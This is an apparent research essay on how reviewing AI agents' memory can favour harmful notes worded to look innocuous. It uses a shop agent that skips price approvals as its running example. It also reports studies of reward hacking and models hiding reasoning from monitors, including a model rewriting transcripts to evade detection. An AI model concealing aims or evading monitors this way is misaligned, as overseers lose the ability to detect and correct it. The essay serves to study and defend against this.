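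Krstić's version of the functional account makes the summarizer's wording harder to classify. In Renaissance Venice, women used belladonna extract to widen their pupils and look more beautiful. Krstić argues, citing modern studies, that wide pupils attract people because they falsely suggest sexual arousal. The women couldn't have known this, but Krstić counts it as unintended deception because the extract worked by creating a false impression.

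A summarizer's calm tone might have a similar history. Human raters may have rewarded calm summaries during training because the summaries reassured them, even when they should have worried. In that case, misleading people would be part of the reason the tone exists. It would not be if the raters rewarded calm summaries for being clear, and a reviewer can't tell from the note which of these happened.

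The table applies the accounts to the four notes, on the assumptions that an entry's survival counts as a benefit to the sender, that reviewers haven't yet allowed for mild wording, and that the summarizer's tone has an innocent history.

| | Traditional account | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Artiga and Paternotte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lucky note** | No | No | No | No |
| **Spreading wording** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
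| **Summarizer's wording** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **Reworded note** | Yes | Only if the agent does it regularly | Yes | Yes |

Skyrms's account classifies the summarizer's wording differently because it requires only that a misleading pattern be beneficial, while the other two non-traditional accounts require that the benefit or the misleading effect explain the pattern. The explanation matters more to a developer. Replacing the summarizer would fix the summarizer's wording but might do little about the spreading wording, because the reviewer would still favor mild notes.

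The functional account best describes the spreading wording, which is neither accidental nor planned. But calling it deception implies nothing about the agent's motives. The agents that wrote the other three notes could have used the same words even if they had never heard of review. Only the agent that wrote the reworded note used a prediction about its overseer to keep the overseer uninformed. This is a step toward scheming but falls short of it, because the agent may have no aim beyond finishing the next import on time.

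### Who sends the signal and who benefits

Skyrms's account and Fallis and Lewis's both require the sender to benefit. The agent seems to be the sender because it writes the notes, but it is hard to say what it gains when a reviewer keeps one. The session that wrote the note is over, and keeping the note doesn't change the underlying model. The agent has a stake only if it cares what later sessions do.

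The memory store as a whole is a worse candidate for the sender, since stores aren't normally copied. If a software company gave each new customer a copy of whichever store had drawn the fewest complaints, well-disguised stores would multiply. A single entry does get copied, but it seems odd to call it the sender when it is also the message.

The functional account avoids this problem. Artiga and Paternotte point out that a stick insect sends no signal, any more than a branch does, yet its shape misleads birds and exists because it misled them in the past. Likewise, the wording of a memory entry can have a misleading function without anyone sending a signal.

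In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) still requires a sender but doesn't require it to benefit. On Birch's account, deception exploits a response that the receiver has for some other reason. Adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, give a purring call when they feed their young, and the young learn to come for food. When a predator appears, adults give the same call without food, which leads the fledglings to safety. The fledglings come because coming has brought them food before, not because they have learned to flee.

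Owners likewise keep mild notes because most are useful, and this habit also protects a harmful note written in the same tone. The babblers also show that deception can benefit the one deceived, so proving a note deceptive would not prove it harmful.

Birch requires the signal to be part of a strategy, meaning a pattern of behavior that passes from one generation to the next. A single note that gets past review by luck isn't a strategy, but a habit of describing approvals as delays could be one if later agents learned it from earlier notes.

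Another possible answer is that the idea itself benefits. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs spread from mind to mind much as genes spread through populations, and that some succeed just because they are good at spreading. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this view, and his *Breaking the Spell* (2006) opens with an ant that keeps climbing a blade of grass because a parasite in its brain needs to get into the stomach of a grazing animal. The climbing benefits the parasite, not the ant, and Dennett suggests that some ideas may similarly lead people to act in ways that help the ideas spread rather than help the people themselves.

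The view that memory entries have interests is a useful warning against assuming that a common note must be good for somebody. It gives a reason to check whether a wording spreads even where it makes the agents work worse and costs the owners money. If it does, it isn't spreading because it is useful. But saying that an entry has an interest in sounding mild only means that mild entries leave more copies, which the covariance in Price's equation already measures. If summarizers rebuild notes instead of copying them, as Sperber's objection suggests, there may not even be a lasting entry to have that interest.

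Dennett's idea of a "free-floating rationale" is more helpful. This is a reason that explains a trait even though nobody has ever had it in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest without knowing that this leaves it more food. Owners keep mild notes, and that is the free-floating rationale for the wording that spreads. The agent that reworded the note, however, has worked out this reason for itself and acts on it.

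### Sincere concealment

An agent might also conceal an aim while being sincere. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved a similar tendency, self-deception, because it helps them deceive others. Liars may give themselves away through signs of conscious deceit, which people who believe their own story don't show. Self-deceivers are also spared the mental effort of lying, and others may punish them less if the truth comes out.

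If this is right, a reviewer who looks for signs of dishonesty will favor aims that agents sincerely describe in innocent terms. The shop's agent could honestly tell a reviewer that the line on interruptions is about finishing on time.

Self-deception is hard to explain if it works like deceiving somebody else. Krstić sets out two paradoxes in which self-deceivers would have to both believe and disbelieve something, and would have to carry out a plan without knowing about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, philosophers who take self-deception to be intentional avoid these paradoxes by dividing the mind in some way, while others deny that it is intentional. Krstić holds that a habit of thought can have the function of misleading its owner without any plan.

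Some philosophers have suggested that in self-deception, a person's earlier self deceives their later self, for instance by hiding information. Krstić objects that this doesn't explain self-deception as it happens. But the arrangement is ordinary for agents with memory. One session could deliberately write a misleading note and end, and every later session could defend the note in good faith. Questioning the current session therefore can't show whether an earlier one meant to mislead.

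In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec argue that von Hippel and Trivers's theory of self-deception neglects both the moral discomfort people feel when they deceive and the question of why anyone should believe a self-deceiver. The second objection applies to review because a reviewer who knows that agents can be sincerely wrong has less reason to be reassured by sincerity. McKay and colleagues propose instead that self-deceivers are partly sending signals to themselves, which would explain why what they say often differs from what they think.

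Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asks why unconscious robots would bother to misinform themselves. The question is a good one for most memory entries, because the theory of self-deception is about people who have a motive and lose sight of it, while the agent that reads "The import runs best without interruptions" may never have had a motive to hide. An old daily file may still mention the forty odd prices, and the agent can open it, so the note is a bad summary but doesn't keep the prices from the agent.

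The theory would fit better if training had given a model an aim it couldn't accurately report. Even then, finding an example wouldn't show that selection had produced the self-deception, since Krstić warns that self-deception need not be adaptive. For the four notes, the theory is mainly useful as a reminder that an honest agent can write a misleading memory.

### Tests that separate the causes

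Neither the wording nor the agent's own account is enough to tell whether the agent intended to conceal anything, so an experimenter has to change the conditions and see what the agent does. The predictions here are based on how each cause works, not on experiments on agent memory.

One way to test whether an agent words its notes to get past the owner is to change what it believes about review. The experimenter gives copies of a memory store to many new sessions with the same tasks, and tells half of them that nobody will read or delete their notes. Earlier selection has shaped every copy equally, and the summarizer's style is the same in every session, so neither should produce a difference between the two halves. If the agent has been wording its notes to get past the owner, the sessions told that nobody will review them should write blunter notes.

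An agent could produce the same result merely by writing more politely when it expects a reader. The experimenter can check this by comparing notes about approvals with notes on harmless subjects such as spreadsheets. If all the notes become blunter, the agent was probably being polite, but if only the notes about approvals do, it was probably hiding something. The test can also miss intended concealment, since an agent that doesn't believe the announcement will go on writing as before.

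Another test uses a new reviewer that sees through the old mild wording, and only some of the agents are told how the new reviewer works.

| Cause of the mild wording | Agent told that review is off | New reviewer, agent not told | New reviewer, agent told how it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | No change | Catches more at first, then fewer over many rounds | Same as when not told |
| **Summarizer's style** | No change | Catches more for as long as the style lasts | Same as when not told |
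| **Agent's intention** | Notes become blunter | Catches more until the agent notices the deletions | Wording changes before the first deletion |

The clearest difference is timing. An agent that knows about a new reviewer can respond in its next note, whereas selection can respond only after that reviewer has deleted something. Selection had likewise given the Swedish chlamydia variant no protection against a test with a second target.

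A quick change of wording doesn't prove bad intent, because the agent may be following the new rules. The experimenter should also check the agent's imports. If the agent stops writing about skipping approval and starts asking for it again, it has obeyed. If its notes change but it keeps importing unchecked prices, it has probably learned to hide the practice.

A single store can contain notes of all four kinds, so these tests can show only which causes are present and roughly how strong each one is. Wording also varies from night to night, so an experimenter would need many copies of the store to distinguish a small difference from random variation.

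### From unintended to intended concealment

Selection could make it easier for an agent to conceal its aims on purpose. After reviewers have spent a year deleting entries from a memory store, it contains hundreds of examples of wording that passed review, and if it keeps old versions, it also contains the wording that reviewers rejected. An agent that reads both can work out what kind of wording passes without going through many rounds of selection.

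To use that knowledge to deceive, the agent would still have to know that somebody reviews the notes and realize that the reviewer would object to this aim if the note stated it plainly. It would also have to care what later sessions do, because an agent concerned only with tonight's import gains nothing from a note that survives until tomorrow. And it would have to want the aim to last more than it wants to be honest with the owner. An agent that didn't meet all of these conditions might still copy the mild style, but not in order to deceive.

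The change could also happen gradually. An agent might first imitate the old notes because that is how notes in this store look. A later agent might record a lesson such as "Notes about approvals get deleted, so write about timing instead." That agent has put the free-floating rationale into words, though it may mean only that the owner wants to read about timing. A session that does have something to hide could then use the lesson unchanged.

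A reviewer who saw that entry would probably delete it at once, since it is far more conspicuous than the notes it recommends. That would remove the explicit advice but leave all the examples, and the next agent to notice the pattern might not write it down.

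## What happened when AI models were penalized for visible reasoning

Training can teach a model not to write some things down, even if no agent ever notices which notes get deleted. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. Developers value this text because a monitor can read it for signs of cheating.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, software scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the software also deducts points for reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

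### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Google does not normally penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, support that policy with a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

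| What Google measured | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| **Hacking-related words in the reasoning** | Down 61% |
| **Features of solutions associated with hacking** | Up 26% |
| **Share of hacks that the model did not mention** | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first figure is about vocabulary, so someone who monitored only the model's words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, while its solutions suggested a rise of a quarter. The third figure is a share of the hacks, not of all the model's solutions, so it could have risen even if the model had hacked less.

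As a rough estimate, suppose the model produced 100 hacks early in the run, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means it produced 126 in a similar period at the end. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, even though the telltale words had become much rarer. The model may have used fewer of those words to describe each hack, or stopped discussing hacks that it considered and rejected.

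In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as much at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the rise in hacking, since models often hack more as they learn what works during training. Two small runs are also not enough to estimate how large the effect would be in another model. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to, which might make them quicker to stop mentioning a subject when doing so is penalized.

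### OpenAI's deliberate test

OpenAI had produced the same effect on purpose a year and a half earlier. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating the tests. A weaker model checked its work for cheating. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it saw only the actions.

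The researchers then included the monitor's assessment of the model's reasoning in the score. A little of this pressure made the model both more capable and better behaved. Under more pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, so the monitor missed most of the remaining cheating. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong pressure to the reasoning, even if that meant accepting some misbehavior they could otherwise have trained away.

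One round of memory review can likewise remove a lot of harm, as in the example of 1,000 entries. Any danger would come from using the same sign repeatedly.

### When a penalty hides the behavior

A penalty on reasoning does not always lead to concealment. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict* (2026), Max Kaufmann and colleagues score a model's output and its reasoning separately and ask whether a model can do well on both. They predict that the reasoning will become less informative when the scores conflict, meaning that the best-scoring output requires reasoning that the other score penalizes. They expect little damage if the reasoning score only rewards something like shorter text. Their training runs supported the prediction about conflict, but models also had difficulty satisfying two conflicting scores, so a model under this pressure may just do worse at the task.

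The shop has a conflict of this kind. The owner complains when the import is late and deletes notes about skipping approval, so an agent that wants to avoid both reactions has to skip approval without writing that it does. If the owner didn't mind opening with yesterday's prices, the agent would gain nothing by skipping approval, and there would be little reason for the aim to survive in any wording.

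Penalties on particular words are especially weak. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Joey Skaf and colleagues (2025) penalized models for using certain strings of text in reasoning that the models needed for a task. The models substituted other text and solved the task in the same way as before. The title calls such reasoning steganographic, meaning that it hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. A shop owner who deletes every note containing "skip" from an agent's memory is applying a similar test.

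Models have a harder time hiding reasoning that they can only do by writing it out. Anthropic relied on this point in its April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It had little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning fully explains the model's actions, but it argued that if a topic is missing from the text, the model probably isn't doing long, step-by-step reasoning about it, because such reasoning depends on the writing. A model can cheat in a quick, simple way without this kind of planning, so it can easily leave the cheat out of its written reasoning.

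### Reasoning that leaked into scoring at Anthropic

Anthropic has also accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to scoring more than once. In April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had given scoring software access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only office tasks, tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. At the time, the company did not know whether the error had significantly affected how the model reasons.

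Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, estimates how many of the episodes used to train several models contained leaked reasoning.

| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.2% |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 5.1% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 1.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 0.27% |
| **Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5** | 2.7% |

The company added that it had found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. Mowshowitz therefore treats the figures as lower bounds.

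According to Mowshowitz, by August Anthropic had also become more pessimistic, believing that the leaks had substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview through its reasoning, though it saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful. In other words, the model seemed to leave out more of what a monitor needs, but not to give false reasons more often.

The main evidence was SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In April, Anthropic reported that the success rate when models wrote long reasoning had risen from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. On a second, similar test, which Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or below an earlier Claude Opus model, depending on the setting.

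This is weaker evidence than Google's. The leak let the scoring software see the reasoning, but the software did not necessarily mark down every admission of a shortcut. Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, and that alone could make it better at keeping a secret. Anthropic had no version of Mythos Preview trained without the leak to compare it with.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* also expresses doubt about the cause. An appendix offers the guess that Anthropic's models do reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of training, but that the accidental leaks are not the main reason. Claude sometimes reasons in its answers and doesn't sharply distinguish the two, so training on how answers should look may also change how its reasoning looks. *Output Supervision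 Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025), by Jacob Drori and colleagues, showed this effect in experiments where models trained against a monitor that saw only their outputs also learned to write safer-looking reasoning.

Redwood Research also argues more generally that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may simply push a model toward hacks they are less likely to notice. This is very close to the argument about memory.

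### How deleting notes differs from training

Penalties in training change the model, so after thousands of scored attempts it behaves differently in every later task, including unscored ones. Deleting a note changes only the memory store. An agent that wrote "Skip approval for price changes" on Monday is unchanged on Tuesday, and may well write the same sentence again if the same problem comes up. Any effect of repeated review therefore has to build up in the notes, through copying.

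In Google's run, the task score presumably rewarded successful hacks while the penalty discouraged mentioning them, so the hacking continued after the mentions stopped. A reviewer who deletes blunt notes from an agent's memory discourages the wording but doesn't reward the behavior. Unless something else favors notes that lead agents to skip price checks, the aim can fade along with the wording, in which case review will have worked.

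The shop owner's complaints could favor such notes, and so could the priority OpenClaw gives to notes that agents recall often. These pressures are probably weaker and less regular than a score after every attempt, and they don't apply to many other aims.

A model that stops mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can still take it, because the habit is in the model. But if an agent stops writing about approvals altogether in its memory, later sessions have no note to learn from, and they will skip the checks only if they are already inclined to or can infer what was left out from a mild remark. A memory entry is therefore more like reasoning that a model has to write down in order to use, which is harder to disguise.

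In memory review, too, acting on a sign can remove it while the behavior it indicated continues, much as malaria parasites lost the protein that tests detect. A test by Anthropic shows that this can happen without lasting changes to the writer, at least if the text goes through enough rounds of rewriting.

Anthropic took transcripts in which its training monitor reliably detected reward hacking and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less detectable. After a single rewrite, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for it to count as a severe issue. The model then had up to ten rounds, with five versions per round, and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

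No one trained the model between rounds, so the improvement came from changes to the text and what the model read about the monitor. But the model was trying to evade detection, and Anthropic considers the ten-round version unrealistically hostile. Notes that agents merge for ordinary reasons would presumably improve more slowly, if at all.

Deletion can also shape a new model if a developer trains it on the remaining text. Anthropic says it trained Mythos Preview partly on earlier models' transcripts, after filters that could read the reasoning had removed some of the data. Those earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Redwood Research worries that later models could partly inherit obscured thinking in this way. Similarly, if a company trained its next agent on a reviewed memory store, the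 reviewer's preferences would shape the agent itself as well as the stored notes.

### An experiment on reviewed memory

None of the memory studies described so far had a reviewer delete entries over repeated rounds and then measured how the surviving entries affected agents' behavior. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to run with simulated shops. It could use 120 identical memory stores, split into three groups of 40. Every shop would have the same model, summarizer and sequence of nightly price lists, some of which would contain errors.

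In the first group, nobody deletes anything. In the third, a model with fixed instructions reads every entry after each round and deletes those that look harmful. Each store in the second group is paired with one in the third and loses the same number of entries, chosen at random. Without the second group, an experimenter could mistake the effect of having fewer entries for the effect of removing suspicious ones, since Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that agents with fuller memories tend to cause more violations.

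The agents would not know about the review or see which entries had been removed, which would limit deliberate rewording. Deliberate rewording calls for the separate tests of intent. After 50 rounds, the experimenter would freeze each memory store and give it to new agents, who could read it but not add to it. All the new agents would face the same set of test nights, which contain 100 wrong prices in total.

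An auditor would then count the wrong prices each agent imported without asking. The auditor would see the import logs but not the notes, and would not know which group a store came from, so the measure of harm would not depend on the reviewer's opinion. Google could tell that hacking had not fallen only because it examined the solutions as well as the visible reasoning.

The experimenter would run the test nights twice, once with the whole store and once after removing every entry the reviewer would flag. The second run measures the harm done by innocuous-looking entries alone. Three possible explanations would give different results, illustrated here with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is for the whole store and the second is without the flagged entries.

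| Wrong prices imported, out of 100 | No review | Random deletion | Deletion by appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review only filters** | 40, then 20 | 36, then 18 | 21, then 18 |
| **Review selects for disguise** | 40, then 20 | 36, then 18 | 33, then 32 |
| **The summarizer makes everything mild** | 40, then 38 | 40, then 38 | 39, then 38 |

If review only filters, the mild entries should do no more harm than in unreviewed stores. If it selects for disguise, they should do more harm, as in the example, where they let through 32 wrong prices instead of 20. If the summarizer is responsible, the reviewer finds little to delete and the three groups look alike.

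The number of stores matters more than the number of entries, because the entries in one store influence each other. If stores in the same group typically differ from their average by 15 wrong prices, then with 40 stores per group, the difference between the two groups' averages has a standard error of about 3.4. A gap of 12 would stand out, but a gap of three or four could easily be chance.

A reviewed store could still fill with mild notes even if no wording ever improved, which could mislead the experimenter. After a reviewer deletes a blunt note, the agent may meet the same problem again and write a new note that happens to be milder. To check for this, the experimenter could have agents with empty memories write notes about the same nights, then put those notes through the same number of reviews without letting anyone copy them. Copying has refined the wording only if entries in the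 reviewed stores pass a further review more often than these notes do.

Repeating the experiment with owners who never complain about a late import would also be useful. If disguise appeared only in shops where the owner complains, that would suggest it needs two conflicting pressures, as it seems to in training. Another version could replace merging with files that agents load and extend word for word. If disguise developed with those files but not in merged stores, Sperber's objection would be right about merges.

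## How to review memory without favoring disguise

A shop owner can change how reviews work without waiting for that experiment. No method will make every harmful entry look harmful, but a reviewer can judge entries by what they do, a developer can limit how long agents keep copying entries that survive review, and an auditor can keep one measurement that nobody uses to decide what to delete.

### Judging entries by their effects

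To test the memory entry "The import runs best without interruptions," an owner can replay the agent's work from the night of 3 June with and without it in memory. If the agent asks about the forty unusual prices only when the entry is missing, the entry does harm, even though it sounds polite.

In the 1,000-entry example, the reviewer deleted 90% of the conspicuous harmful entries and 10% of the innocuous-looking ones. The table compares that with an audit that judges entries by their effects and removes 60% of the harmful ones, whatever their wording.

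| Harmful entries left | Conspicuous | Innocuous-looking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| **After one review by appearance** | 6 | 36 | 42 |
| **After two reviews by appearance** | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| **After one audit by effects** | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| **After two audits by effects** | 10 | 6 | 16 |

After one round the totals are almost the same, so an owner who tried each method once would see little difference. But after the audit, 40% of the harmful entries still look innocuous, the same share as before, so a second audit works as well as the first. If agents then copy the remaining entries, the mildly worded harmful ones have no advantage over the other harmful ones.

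An auditor that reads only the text of notes can stop plainly harmful aims more often than subtler ones. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, prompted agents to hold an unwanted aim that they couldn't yet act on. They then checked whether a later agent, without that prompt, carried out the aim after reading the first agent's notes. It did so in 58% of runs, or 27% when a model read each note and blocked the ones that looked bad. With this auditor, the rate fell from 48% to 14% for plainly harmful aims, but only from 68% to 40% for subtler ones, which agents could word as ordinary policies or lessons. With equal numbers of runs of each kind, subtler aims would rise from 59% to 74% of the aims carried out. This is evidence of filtering, not selection, because the auditor screened the notes only once.

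In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that judges an agent's skills partly by their effects. Skills are short how-to notes that the agent distills from its own work. The gate admitted a new skill only after software had checked its format, the agent had tried 14 reserved tasks with and without it, and a model had checked it for invented facts, contradictions and unsafe advice. An agent that kept every skill improved until the third round and then lost most of the gain. The gated agent improved in all five rounds and finished ten points above the other agent's best score, with about a fifth as many skills. Dropping any of the checks made the results worse, especially dropping the test with and without the skill.

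But that gate measured success at tasks. The shop's note would easily pass such a test, because imports that skip approval finish on time, so the owner has to count wrong prices instead.

### What tests of effects cost and miss

Small effects take many runs to detect. If an entry raises the share of nights with a bad import from 5% to 10%, the owner needs about 430 runs with it and 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% significance level. The same runs with the full store can be reused for every entry, but each entry needs its own runs without it, so a store of 1,000 entries needs 430,000 of those runs. The owner could instead remove blocks of 50 entries at a time, then test individual entries only in the blocks that show an effect. The first stage would then take about 9,000 runs.

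Removing entries one at a time also fails when several support the same behavior. *R²Orch* (2026), a paper on agents that improve their own skills, gives a simple case in which an agent always succeeds with either of two skills and always fails with neither. Removing only one skill doesn't change the result, so neither skill appears to matter. In the shops, the same could happen with the line about interruptions and "Owner prefers to hear about the import only if it fails outright", because either might be enough to sustain the behavior. This weakness is serious for the argument about review because an entry that has spread by copying will have many near-duplicates.

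The audit by Tan and colleagues replays failures with one memory entry removed at a time. It worked well when planted entries made up 15% to 20% of the store, but at about 25%, attacks still succeeded in 40% to 87% of cases because the planted entries supported one another. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier state of the memory when planted entries reach that share. A second gate used by Shang and colleagues might prevent some of the build-up, because it admits a skill only if the skill improves the whole set, and a duplicate doesn't.

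Some entries do harm only in situations the test leaves out, as the severance summary did when employee C wrote in. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, later agents attempted the unwanted action in 72% of runs with a suitable opportunity and 32% of runs without one. A test without the opportunity would have missed more than half of the attempts.

The table is therefore optimistic. Suppose 20 of the 100 harmful entries matter only on rare nights, such as when a supplier changes currency, and the audit always misses them while catching three quarters of the other 80. It still removes 60 entries in the first round, but only 15 in the second. That leaves 25 instead of 16, and 20 of them are the entries the audit always misses. So repeated audits by effects also concentrate whatever they can't detect. But softer wording won't help an entry get past them, and an entry that survives because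 it seldom does harm does less harm overall. Changing the test nights from one audit to the next would catch more.

### Checking entries when the agent uses them

A monitor can avoid guessing about future circumstances by waiting until a request arrives. The monitor in *Remembering More, Risking More* checks each request against the retrieved memory entries. It caught 97.0% of memory-induced violations (its recall) on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar stream. Its combined scores for recall and precision were 0.692 and 0.573, which imply that only about 54% and 40% of its alarms were correct.

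When the monitor raises an alarm, the software can leave out the suspect entry, answer without any memory, or send the request for checking. Leaving an entry out of one answer doesn't delete it, so the monitor needn't affect which wordings stay in memory. But the monitor predicted leaks, outdated facts and unauthorized promises in office email, which is a narrower task than judging aims, and the results don't show that it would detect a note that makes an agent less careful.

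Das and colleagues recommend checking, just before the agent acts, whether the current task justifies the action. The shop could require approval for any price that has moved by more than 30%, regardless of what is in the agent's notes. The owner could then prevent most of the harm from the bad entry without having to find it.

### Interrupting the copying

In the copying example, innocuous-looking harmful entries doubled in nine rounds. Resetting the store every nine rounds would keep them from more than doubling and give their wording only nine rounds to improve. But the agent would also forget everything useful it had learned since the last reset. An owner could keep plain facts and clear only lessons and preferences, though the severance summary shows that facts aren't always safe.

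Waiting for new notes to bury the old ones is less reliable. Das and colleagues followed eight cases in which later sessions added a lot to the memory. In five, the original aim was still almost fully effective after 100 unrelated sessions.

Expiry dates are less drastic than resets, but their effect depends on when the countdown starts. GitHub's *Copilot Memory* describes a coding assistant that deletes any stored fact or preference not used for 28 days. The countdown may restart when the assistant checks an entry and uses it. This clears out clutter, but the shop's agent would use the line about interruptions every night, so it would never expire. Expiry interrupts copying only if the countdown starts at the original event and a merged entry inherits the date of its oldest source.

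If the fifty shops kept separate memory stores, a wording that got past the reviewer in one shop couldn't spread to the other 49, but each agent would have to learn about Supplier B's spreadsheet for itself. Separation also helps less if one model reviews all fifty stores by the same standard, because that reviewer pushes every store in the same direction.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works best when somebody knows roughly when the problem began. It can't refund customers who have already paid the wrong price. It can also bring back entries that people deleted after the earlier state was saved, so Lin and colleagues require those deletions to remain in effect after a rollback. If nothing else changes, the agent may write the same notes again.

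Anthropic dealt with that last problem while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training, then changed the training tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again.

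### Tracing an entry to its cause

The shop's trouble began because the agent stopped the whole import over forty prices. If it had imported the ordinary prices and held back the odd ones, the shop would have opened with mostly new prices and the owner would have had little to complain about. Changing the software to do this removes the reason for the note. If a reviewer only deletes the note, the agent will probably write another after the next bad night.

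Recurring phrasing in memory can also come from the model that summarizes the notes. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports on models that rewrote skills for 30 rounds. Three independent chains of rewriting followed nearly the same path toward the version the model would have written by itself. A reviewer who deletes a summarizer's usual phrasing should therefore expect it to return. The rewritten skills also performed worse than the originals, and restoring the content that the model would not have written unaided recovered the most performance, which is a good reason to keep original notes beside their summaries.

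If a bad entry has already influenced others, the repair has to include those too. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, deleting only the harmful source skills recovered 17% of the lost performance. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that records which memories each claim, plan and action relied on. Once someone identifies a faulty memory, the software uses those records to trace what depended on it. It keeps conclusions that have independent support, sets aside derived memories that don't, and reruns only the steps that the corrected answer needs.

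In 150 test cases, this narrower repair produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, which relied on a model's judgment, redid more of the work, and used more model calls. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure recurred 26.6% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

Deleting every memory derived from a removed one can destroy a lot of good memory. Lin and colleagues describe a system that deletes everything derived from a forgotten source. Forgetting 1% of the turns in a set of conversations erased 73% of the derived memories when the agent had summarized whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarized four turns at a time. Developers can limit this loss by having the agent summarize only a few turns at a time.

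Tracing works best when a memory points to something that anyone can check. GitHub's coding agents store the location of the code that supports each memory. When GitHub (2026) planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent locations, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories. The line about interruptions has no such location because it comes from a complaint made one night. The complaint was real, but Liu and Zhao's reviewers often accepted conclusions that went beyond genuine evidence of that kind.

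### An audit that never decides deletions

Once a reviewer deletes whatever a test flags and agents copy the rest, passing the test becomes weaker evidence that an entry is safe. The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* explains a similar problem in training. In its example, only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned AI, one with the aims its developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change would let any misaligned AI pass.

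If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, an AI that passes is probably still only 10% likely to be aligned, because training will tend to find the tiny change. If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any AI that fails and starts again with another idea, an AI that passes is 50% likely to be aligned. Of every 100 AIs, nine aligned ones and nine misaligned ones would pass.

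Discarding failures and starting afresh is filtering, and it doesn't change what passing the test means. Memory review works the same way as long as new entries come from new events, but it becomes more like penalizing failures when agents copy the entries that survived. The post concedes that a poor test helps little either way. If only 1% of AIs are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful when held back from it, and that what developers leave out of training affects what they can still measure.

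For the shops, an auditor could take a frozen copy of the memory store each month, pick 50 entries at random, and test their effects. The auditor would tell the owner what share did harm, but not which entries they were. If 5% of the store is harmful, one sample could easily contain anything from none to five harmful entries, so the trend over several months matters more than a single result. A worrying trend should lead to a reset or a change in the summarizer. An entry that exposes passwords should still be removed, although each such removal makes the audit a little less independent, as does adjusting the ordinary reviewer until the audit's results improve.

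Anthropic has faced this problem in training, where penalizing a model's visible reasoning can teach the model to hide it. In summer 2026, the company built a classifier that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment. For its training environments, it used a similar classifier "modified to avoid incentivizing the model to evade this new monitoring". Anthropic explains why it made the change but not how, so other developers can't copy it from that description.

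Varying the ordinary reviewer also weakens selection for any one kind of wording. Suppose the line about interruptions has a 90% chance of passing a reviewer who looks for alarming words and a 30% chance of passing one who asks which safety check a note would discourage. The line has a 66% chance of surviving four reviews by the first reviewer, but only a 7% chance if the two take turns. Wording that satisfies both reviewers can still spread, and using both will remove more harmless notes.

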